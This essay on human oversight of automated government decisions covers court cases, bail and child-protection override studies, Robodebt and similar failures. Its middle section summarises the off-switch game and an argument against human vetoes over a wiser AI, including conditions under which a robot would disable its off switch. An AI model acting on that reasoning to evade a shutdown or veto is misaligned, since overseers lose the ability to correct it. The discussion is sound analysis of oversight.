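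American courts have reached different results on secret formulas. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a program from the software company SAS to rate teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved. Teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. SAS kept its code secret, and the teachers' own expert couldn't reproduce the ratings from the information available. The district didn't check the ratings, and it told teachers that correcting one person's rating could change everyone else's.

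The teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal judge rejected most of its claims but let it go to trial on the claim that the district denied teachers a fair procedure by giving them no meaningful way to check for mistakes. The judge suggested that SAS could keep its methods secret, but that the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on its ratings. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such ratings if the teachers had no way to verify them. Teachers didn't get the formula, but the settlement protected all of them rather than one person.

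In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, although the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court required warnings about COMPAS, barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It considered Loomis's treatment fair because he could check the answers and public records behind his score, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

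Those other grounds do distinguish the case from Houston, where a rating could be the main reason for a dismissal. The point about checking the records is weaker, since correct records don't show that the formula weighed them properly. After the ruling, Loomis could do little except ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and it declined.

English law also requires officials to inform themselves before they decide. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep the grammar schools that the previous council had agreed to replace. It had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right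 question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had never established whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI recommendations have the same duty. They should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task, and should look harder the more they rely on it. This older duty could matter a good deal in Britain, because the statutory right to contest automated decisions (discussed in "How to divide the powers, and who controls the override") doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. At the invented agency, an official who treated a flag as proof of an overpayment would be wrong three times out of four, and could have learned this by asking for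 the error rate.

Judges find a breach of this duty of inquiry only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if asking more questions would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes essential once an authority depends on that system. Courts may already expect more when liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case that suggests a heavier duty for some decisions to detain migrants.

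A supplier's secrecy is unlikely to be much of an excuse for a public body. In the 2020 facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges found this commercially understandable, but said the force still had to meet its own duty under equality law. By contrast, New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports that judges recently upheld police use of live facial recognition because clear safeguards governed it. Both cases show that a court can examine how a public body runs a whole system, even when only one or two people bring the claim.

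When someone wins a case under the Tameside duty, the court usually cancels the decision, and the authority must decide again with better information. A benefits claimant could therefore win and still be refused again after an official has found out how often the software was wrong.

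## Who can override a decision, and when an override helps

A court that overturns a refusal of benefits changes the result for one claimant. The program that flagged her keeps screening everyone else, and usually only people outside the court can stop or redesign it.

### Three levels of override

According to GISWatch, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups between 2014 and 2019. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, the program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, and the result determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks and ministers could both overrule the program. A clerk who disagreed with a result could refuse it, which was a case override because it changed the outcome for one person.

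The Polish government had the power to override the whole scoring program, and scrapped it after the country's human rights commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal. A clerk who thought the scoring was unfair to single parents could help a parent whose case they were handling, but had no power to help the others.

Goal revision changes what a system is for. NHS Blood and Transplant can revise the goal of the British liver allocation scheme, and began to do so in 2025, when it moved towards ranking patients by need.

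Staff overrides, which officials often cite when people complain about a system, can help someone whose record contains a mistake. They don't help a 30-year-old whom the liver scheme ranks low because it counts only five years of survival. A reviewer who accepts the five-year limit will find nothing wrong with that patient's score.

### Overrides that work in one direction

Some officials may make a decision more lenient but not harsher. A US president can pardon a federal prisoner or shorten the sentence, but cannot lengthen it. The invented benefits agency could adopt the same rule by letting reviewers clear a flagged claimant but not open an investigation that the program did not suggest. Even careless reviewers could not add to the 4,900 wrongful flags, and at worst would let some overpaid claimants go.

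A rule that lets officials override a program only to soften its recommendation can greatly change how they use their discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. A program recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released 54% of those defendants. It recommended release in the rest, and judges detained 12% of those defendants. Judges therefore overrode the program to detain in about 10% of all cases and to release in about 9%, so a rule that allowed only softening would have blocked more than half of their overrides. Pretrial officers, who can also recommend overriding the program, did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

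One-way overrides are harder to design when a decision affects two people with opposing interests. In Allegheny County's child protection service, dropping an investigation is lenient to the parents but may leave a child in danger. The county's rules favor investigating. Call screeners can open an investigation whatever the program's score, but need a supervisor's approval to drop a case the program labels "mandatory". The liver scheme has no lenient direction, because moving one patient up the list moves another down.

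Under a softening rule, two people with the same flag and the same evidence may also get different results if reviewers find one more sympathetic than the other. And an agency that expects its staff to soften decisions has less reason to worry about a harsh threshold.

### The beginner and the world champion

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. The argument assumes only that the AI is usually right when it and the human disagree, not that it is infallible. A veto changes the result only when they disagree, so it would usually replace a good decision with a bad one.

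He adds that people will probably veto the wrong proposals. If an AI understood ethics better than people do, its most valuable corrections would be to the mistakes people were most attached to, which may include their views on the suffering of wild animals. People would also be most eager to block those corrections.

The early period of joint decisions that he proposes also has a parallel in chess, where for some years a human working with a program could beat a stronger program playing alone. The disagreement is over what should happen once the human no longer adds anything.

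Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a good government decision, as they do on what counts as winning at chess, it would still matter how often the system and the person who can override it are wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A simple model can include both.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The action's utility, U, measures how good it would be for the human, and is negative if the action would do harm. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U. It moves first and can act immediately, ask the human or switch itself off. If it asks, the human can let it act or switch it off.

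| Robot's choice | Human's choice | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | None | U |
| Asks first | Lets it go ahead | U |
| Asks first | Switches it off | 0 |
| Switches itself off | None | 0 |

Acting at once stands for anything that gets round human control, such as disabling the switch. Asking first gives the human a veto.

Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect overseer lets every good action through and blocks every bad one, which raises the value to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

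Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions go ahead only 1 − p of the time, and bad ones slip through p of the time:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

This is better than 2 only if p is below 0.4. The robot is wrong 40% of the time, so the veto helps only if the overseer is wrong less often. When gains and losses are the same size, this holds for any numbers, and Bentham's Bulldog is right that nobody should give a veto to someone less reliable than the system.

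The result changes when mistakes cost more than successes gain. Let q be the probability that the action is good, G what a good one gains and L what a bad one loses. The veto saves L whenever the overseer blocks a bad action, and costs G whenever the overseer blocks a good one. It therefore helps if

(1 − q)(1 − p)L > qpG, which means L/G > qp / ((1 − q)(1 − p))

If the system is right 99% of the time and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.099 / 0.009 = 11. The overseer is ten times as likely to be wrong as the system, but the veto still helps if the harm from a bad act is more than 11 times the benefit of a good one.

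| System is right | Overseer is wrong | Veto pays if a bad act costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.17 times the gain from a good one |
| 99% | 10% | 11 times |
| 99% | 40% | 66 times |
| 99.9% | 10% | 111 times |

Many government decisions meet the second of these conditions. When a program suspends a benefit, the public saves a few hundred pounds if the decision is right, but a family may lose its home if it is wrong. Retiming a set of traffic lights is different, because a bad choice does about as much harm as a good one does good, and engineers can reverse it the next day. The last row also supports Bentham's Bulldog in one respect, because the better a system gets, the larger the possible harm has to be to justify a veto by the same overseer.

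### What the sums assume

The most important assumption is that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the system's. Suppose an overseer is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but cannot follow the system's reasoning when the system is wrong, and so lets every bad act through. The rest of its mistakes consist of blocking about 9% of good acts. This veto prevents no harm and stops some good acts, so it makes things worse however high the stakes are.

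The overseer can also be wrong at different rates about good and bad acts. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time, and the overseer blocks 1% of its good acts and half of its bad ones. This veto helps once a bad act does about twice as much harm as a good act does good. A veto over a reliable system does harm mainly by blocking good acts, so an overseer who rarely intervenes can be more useful than one who catches more bad acts but also blocks more good ones.

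Human error may also depend on how much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an overseer who errs mostly when the stakes are low. The overseer allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the overseer misjudges an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 or −10 only 12% of the time. This makes a veto more attractive than a fixed error rate does. Bentham's Bulldog's argument about wild animals implies the opposite pattern, in which people make their worst mistakes about the most valuable actions. The first pattern seems more plausible for a wrong tax bill, and the second for a moral question that most people have never considered.

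The game also assumes that blocking an action does no harm. But a benefits agency that blocks its own payment run leaves people without money, and review takes time even when the action is correctly approved. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the further assumption that the human knows the value of the action and only the robot is uncertain. A civil servant reviewing a complicated tax reform is in almost the opposite position.

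Finally, the robot has to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the game to find out when it would. With a perfect overseer it always would, because the human stops only harmful actions and the robot doesn't want to cause harm. But a robot that is certain about what the human wants has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery would be right to ignore the toddler's attempts to switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when humans are fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But designers can't make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless at choosing what to propose.

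Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that finds another way to learn what people want might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Their proof also doesn't apply to a robot with aims of its own, because it assumes that the robot's aim is to do what is good for the human.

People deciding whether to keep a veto can use the same calculation, but they have to estimate how often the system is right. Suppose they think it is right 99% of the time, but see a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault and is right only half the time. Their overall estimate falls to about 96.6%. If the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, the veto is now worth keeping once a bad act does about 3 times as much harm as a good act does good, instead of 11 times. There is more room for such a doubt with a new system than with Carlsen, whose record almost rules it out.

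### What reviewers do in practice

Whether an override helps depends on how often overseers are wrong in practice, and governments have mostly assumed that they rarely are. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that no human takes part in. Others require that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the program, weigh all the evidence and feel free to disagree. The documents rarely cite evidence that officials can do this.

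Green concludes from the research that they mostly can't. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a program's output, which many policies recommend, sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training people to check the output did not get rid of automation bias. Green's review covers experiments with members of the public as well as officials at work, so it doesn't give an error rate that an agency could use in the calculation above. But given its findings, anyone who says that a human reviewer makes a system safe should have to prove it.

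People don't always defer more to machines than to other people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers, given a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This result doesn't show that participants resisted bad advice, since they could have deferred to both sources equally.

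The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this result, but participants were also more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Reviewers who behave this way will correct a program's mistakes about some people but not others. The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case that alertness may fade.

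Outside the laboratory, the rate at which officials override programs varies enormously.

| Officials | What they overrode | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre clerks | The group that the program chose | Just under 1 in 100 |
| US bail judges | Recommendations to release | 12% |
| Allegheny call screeners | "Mandatory" investigations | 34% |
| US bail judges | Recommendations to detain | 54% |

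The Polish figure comes from early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. A rate that low suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. If the program had been right 99% of the time, an ideal clerk would have overridden it in about one case in 100. Similarly, a rate of 54% doesn't show that judges were deciding well. To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to know what would have happened without them.

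### A glitch in Allegheny

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to study when overrides help. The county introduced its screening program, which gave scores from 1 to 20, in August 2016. It later discovered that the software had been misreading some of its data, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had done in 11,802 cases.

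Screeners investigated 66% of all the cases that the program labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest, so the screeners had apparently noticed real problems that the displayed score missed.

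They adjusted to the program's advice while still resisting some of its mistakes. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%.

The result is encouraging, but screeners still went along with 57% of the mistaken labels, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Screeners could correct individual cases, but their hundreds of sensible decisions did not lead anyone to the fault, and the program kept producing wrong scores.

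### Judges who do worse than the program

The strongest evidence against overrides in individual cases comes from a study of bail judges. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimising the risk that those released would miss a court date or commit a new offence.

A judge who releases more people will naturally see more of them get into trouble, so the researchers compared each judge with what the program would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

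On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% beat the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar-looking cases, but made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence while on bail.

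The researchers could estimate how many good judges there were much more reliably than they could identify them. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, luck affects the results too much. The city would therefore have trouble letting only the best judges override the program.

The Allegheny and bail studies seem to conflict because they tested different skills. In Allegheny, a fault gave screeners a wrong score, but the correct records were elsewhere in the same computer system, so a careful person could see that the two didn't match. The bail program used mostly correct facts, and the judges were trying to make a better forecast from them. People have long been worse than simple formulas at forecasting behaviour. Checking a benefits claim is closer to the Allegheny task, because the answer already exists and an official can look for it in payslips and bank statements.

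### Newer evidence

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first figure seen) among people using AI to assess tissue samples. Time pressure increased the influence of the AI's suggestions on their answers. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to disregard good advice. Participants were more confident when they had relied more on the AI, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review was independent.

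According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. An agency can change at least the last two.

### Conditions for a useful review

A reviewer needs information that the program did not supply. Allegheny's screeners could hear the caller and open the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence. A reviewer who sees only the program's summary will tend to make the same mistakes as the program. More information about how the program produced the score might have helped the screeners notice the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that it might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records. DWP avoids this problem in its advances system by not showing reviewers the risk score.

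The reviewer also has to know how to use this information. Allegheny's screeners had learned to do the job before the program was introduced. Staff who join later may never have made such a decision unaided, and even experienced people lose skills they no longer practise. An agency's reviewers could therefore do well in the first year and much worse in the tenth. Regularly deciding cases without a score would help prevent this.

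Time is the easiest condition to remove without anybody noticing. An agency that cuts the time per case from 20 minutes to two can still truthfully say that a human reviews every decision. Polish clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the program's choices in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

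Reviewers also need real authority. After ICE's detention software stopped recommending release, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. In Allegheny, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, but they got it often enough that overrides remained common. Requiring a supervisor's approval seems to do less harm than making that approval hard to get.

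Even a reviewer with full authority may not use it if disagreement is risky. The Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors, while elected judges face voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then soon returned to normal. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny altered the judges' decisions without noticeably improving them.

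A recommendation can change how much blame a person risks by making a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. A likely reason is that a judge who releases a defendant on a program's advice can share the blame if something goes wrong, while one who overrides a recommendation to detain must take all of it. So an agency that wants honest disagreement has to protect reviewers whose reasonable decisions turn out badly, as well as those who displease a manager.

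Agencies can test whether their reviewers meet these conditions. Green wants them to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system. The Allegheny fault was an accidental test of this, but repeating it deliberately with children at risk would be wrong. An agency could instead take closed cases in which it knows the right answer, attach some incorrect flags, and count how many its reviewers catch in the time they normally have.

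### Reviewing the benefits agency's flags

Suppose the invented benefits agency adopts setting A and asks staff to review each flag before it opens an investigation. Staff can clear flagged claimants but can't flag new ones. They reverse 30% of the wrongful flags and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flags from setting A | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 1,600 | 80 | 1,520 |
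| Correct claims (wrongful flags) | 4,900 | 1,470 | 3,430 |
| Total | 6,500 | 1,550 | 4,950 |

These reviewers reverse 1,550 flags and are right about 1,470 of them (95%). The reversals spare those 1,470 people an investigation but miss 80 overpayments. Leaving aside the time reviewers spend, the reversals are worthwhile unless the agency thinks a wrongful flag is less than about 5% as bad as a missed overpayment.

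Still, 69% of the flags that reviewers uphold are wrongful (3,430 of 4,950), compared with 75% before the review. To bring that share down to half, reviewers would have to reverse 69% of the wrongful flags instead of 30%. An agency could truthfully tell the public that "a trained member of staff has confirmed every case" even though most of the people under investigation had done nothing wrong.

Moving to setting B would do far more for honest claimants than the reviewers can. It produces only 980 wrongful flags even without a review, though it catches 520 fewer overpayments than setting A does with one. The reviewers can't make that change because they can override only individual cases, and someone else controls the threshold. The program will wrongly flag about 4,900 more people next year, however many the reviewers cleared this year. But whoever controls the threshold can use the reviewers'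 reversals to find where the program goes wrong. If 1,000 of the 1,470 reversals involved the same mismatch between two earnings records, the agency could correct the rule behind them once and spare people with that mismatch both the flag and the review.

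## How errors are found, stopped and repaired

When the invented benefits agency wrongly flags someone, the fault may lie in that person's record, in the program, or in what the agency asked the program to do. An employer who reports £900 of wages instead of £90 causes an error in one case. If the program misreads every payslip from people paid weekly, the error is in the system and will recur until somebody changes the code. An error in the goal can do harm even when the program does what its designers intended, as with the five-year limit in the British liver scheme.

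| Where the error is | Who can correct it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A reviewer or tribunal | Change the decision |
| The system | The operator, or a court that can bind it | Change the program and reopen every decision it affected |
| The goal | A minister, parliament or other goal-setter | Decide again what the system is for |

Appeals suit errors in one case, since they usually change the result only for the person who appealed.

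### What appeals miss

After the agency's staff have reviewed the flags from setting A, 3,430 people with correct claims still face an investigation. Suppose the agency stops their payments during the investigation, 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win. The appeals correct the error for 274 people (3,430 × 0.1 × 0.8), but not for the other 3,156. A tribunal that decided every appeal correctly would help only 69 more. Doubling the share of people who appeal would help another 274, but more than four in five would still have no remedy.

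The agency could present these figures favourably by saying that tribunals overturn fewer than 6% of its decisions, since the 274 successful appeals are 5.5% of the 4,950 flags that staff upheld.

The assumed rates are close to those in Medicare Advantage, the programme through which private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans. According to the health research organisation KFF, these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

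Appeal results can't show how often a system is wrong, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, while others don't appeal because they are ill or don't know that they can. Finding that 80% of challenged refusals were wrong therefore doesn't show that 80% of unchallenged ones were too.

A random audit can. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the 4,950 upheld flags by lottery and investigates each one thoroughly. About 207 will turn out to be wrongful, or 69%. The margin of error, which covers the true figure in 19 samples out of 20, is

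1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 300) ≈ 0.05

The auditor could therefore report that between 64% and 74% of upheld flags are wrongful, or roughly 3,200 to 3,700 people. At three hours a case, the audit would take 900 hours, about half a year's work for one person. It would clear only the 207 people in the sample found to be wrongly flagged. Whether the others were cleared would depend on what the agency did with the result.

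### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years despite appeals, an ombudsman and repeated legal warnings. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS) used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to explain the difference, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

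But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual earnings are A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight.

Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. This person was entitled to the full A$500. Using the averaged earnings reduces the calculated entitlement to A$50, which creates a false debt of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. Averaging also understates earnings in the half of the year when the person had a job, but that doesn't cancel the error because they claimed nothing then.

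Income averaging does little harm to someone with a steady wage. Before 2015, officials rarely used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular earnings. People on benefits often have irregular earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. DHS looked as far back as 2010-11, so people might need payslips at least five years old to disprove a debt.

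Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Several people took their own lives while DHS was pursuing them.

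### Why the warnings did not stop it

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), the department responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. DHS ran its own check that year and found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in March left out averaging and said no legislation was needed. It was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

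About 60% of people in a 2015 pilot didn't respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. This should have caused alarm, because people who didn't respond were given debts based on averaging. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department but never sent it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns.

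Many people who appealed won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that hearings at this level were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. DHS could have appealed, which might have produced a public ruling, or it could have stopped averaging. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, said its predecessors "just pretended the decisions weren't happening". Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, but the program kept creating others.

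The manager of the appeals branch later admitted to a royal commission that she had not read Carney's key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The staff had other work, but somebody could have sorted the rulings by legal grounds and read those that rejected averaging.

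The best chance to stop the scheme came in January 2017, when public criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate and DHS paused the online system. DHS's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging, but the royal commission found that the permanent head halted this work because it might reveal the problem to the Ombudsman. DSS gave the Ombudsman its 2014 advice but falsely said that the plan had changed since then. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it. Meanwhile, Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of DHS, had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the royal commission called an abuse of power.

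The government ended the scheme only when it faced the prospect of a public court ruling. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid helped two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, bring test cases in the Federal Court. DHS cancelled Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on the method, but the litigation led it to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised that September that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded Amato's case.

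### Fault and repayment

The royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services during the preparation of the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the former minister Scott Morrison, and decided that there was too little admissible evidence to refer anyone to prosecutors.

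These findings concern deception, not bribes. Officials who protect a minister's policy may also be protecting their careers, which is a private interest. The program produced the false debts without any such interest.

In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and promised refunds. It settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants used them to challenge the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved in June 2026.

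About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. People whose whole debt came from averaging, and who repaid some of it, can take A$1,750 without proving any loss or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

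### Four other failures

Other governments have taken anything from four days to many years to correct an automated system.

| | Who noticed | Who could stop it | How long it took | What people got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Government lawyers, staff and benefit recipients | Ministers and department heads | More than 4 years | Refunds and A$587 million in compensation |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Accused claimants and their lawyers | The state unemployment agency | Nearly 2 years | Refunds of about US$21 million and a US$20 million settlement |
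| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Parents and a lawyer | Tax office, ministers, highest administrative court | 5 years from the lawyer's first complaints | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| School grades, England | Pupils and teachers | Ministers and the exams regulator | 4 days | Their teachers' grades, if higher |
| Relief grant, South Africa | Applicants and campaigners | Ministers and courts | Still unresolved after more than 4 years | Nothing yet for people wrongly refused |

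Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to detect fraud, and between October 2013 and August 2015 it treated the system's results as final. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that no human double-checked the results and that the agency added large penalties automatically. The agency first estimated that the fraud findings had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). When staff later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that no human had checked, they reversed 93%.

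Michigan's unemployment agency stopped the automatic findings much sooner than Australia did, but repair was slow. Claimants sued in 2015, then argued for years over whether they had sued in time and whether they could claim damages from the state. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, who got back more than the state had taken from them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

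The Dutch tax office, which also paid childcare benefits, asked parents to prove that they had paid their own share of the fees. A parent who couldn't account for a few hundred euros might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The office also used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and for some years the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began complaining in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for more than 200 families, but the tax office did not pay it.

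Most parents who appealed lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law until October 2019. After journalists and members of parliament uncovered more of the story, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts in December 2020. The government resigned a month later. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but many were still waiting for it to assess their full losses.

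England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used a program to fit each ranking to the school's results from earlier years, adjusting for how well the current pupils had done in the past. An excellent pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' more generous predictions, which helped private schools.

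About 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils received them on 13 August and protested in the streets. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave everyone their teacher's grade unless the calculated one was higher. The main error was in Ofqual's goal of keeping national results in line with earlier years. The grading program did this fairly well, but many people thought it unjust to limit a pupil's grade because of what earlier pupils had achieved.

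South Africa pays a relief grant, now R370 a month, to about 8 million working-age adults with little or no income. New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online and gave bank account checks priority over government databases when the two conflicted. Monthly approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, though the rules had also lowered the income limit. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that a deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money for somebody else.

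Rejected applicants could appeal but could not add new evidence, so someone whose loan had been counted as income couldn't prove it was a loan. The groups challenging the rules told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed, allAfrica (2026) reports. That rate alone can't show whether the original decisions were nearly always right or the appeals process didn't work.

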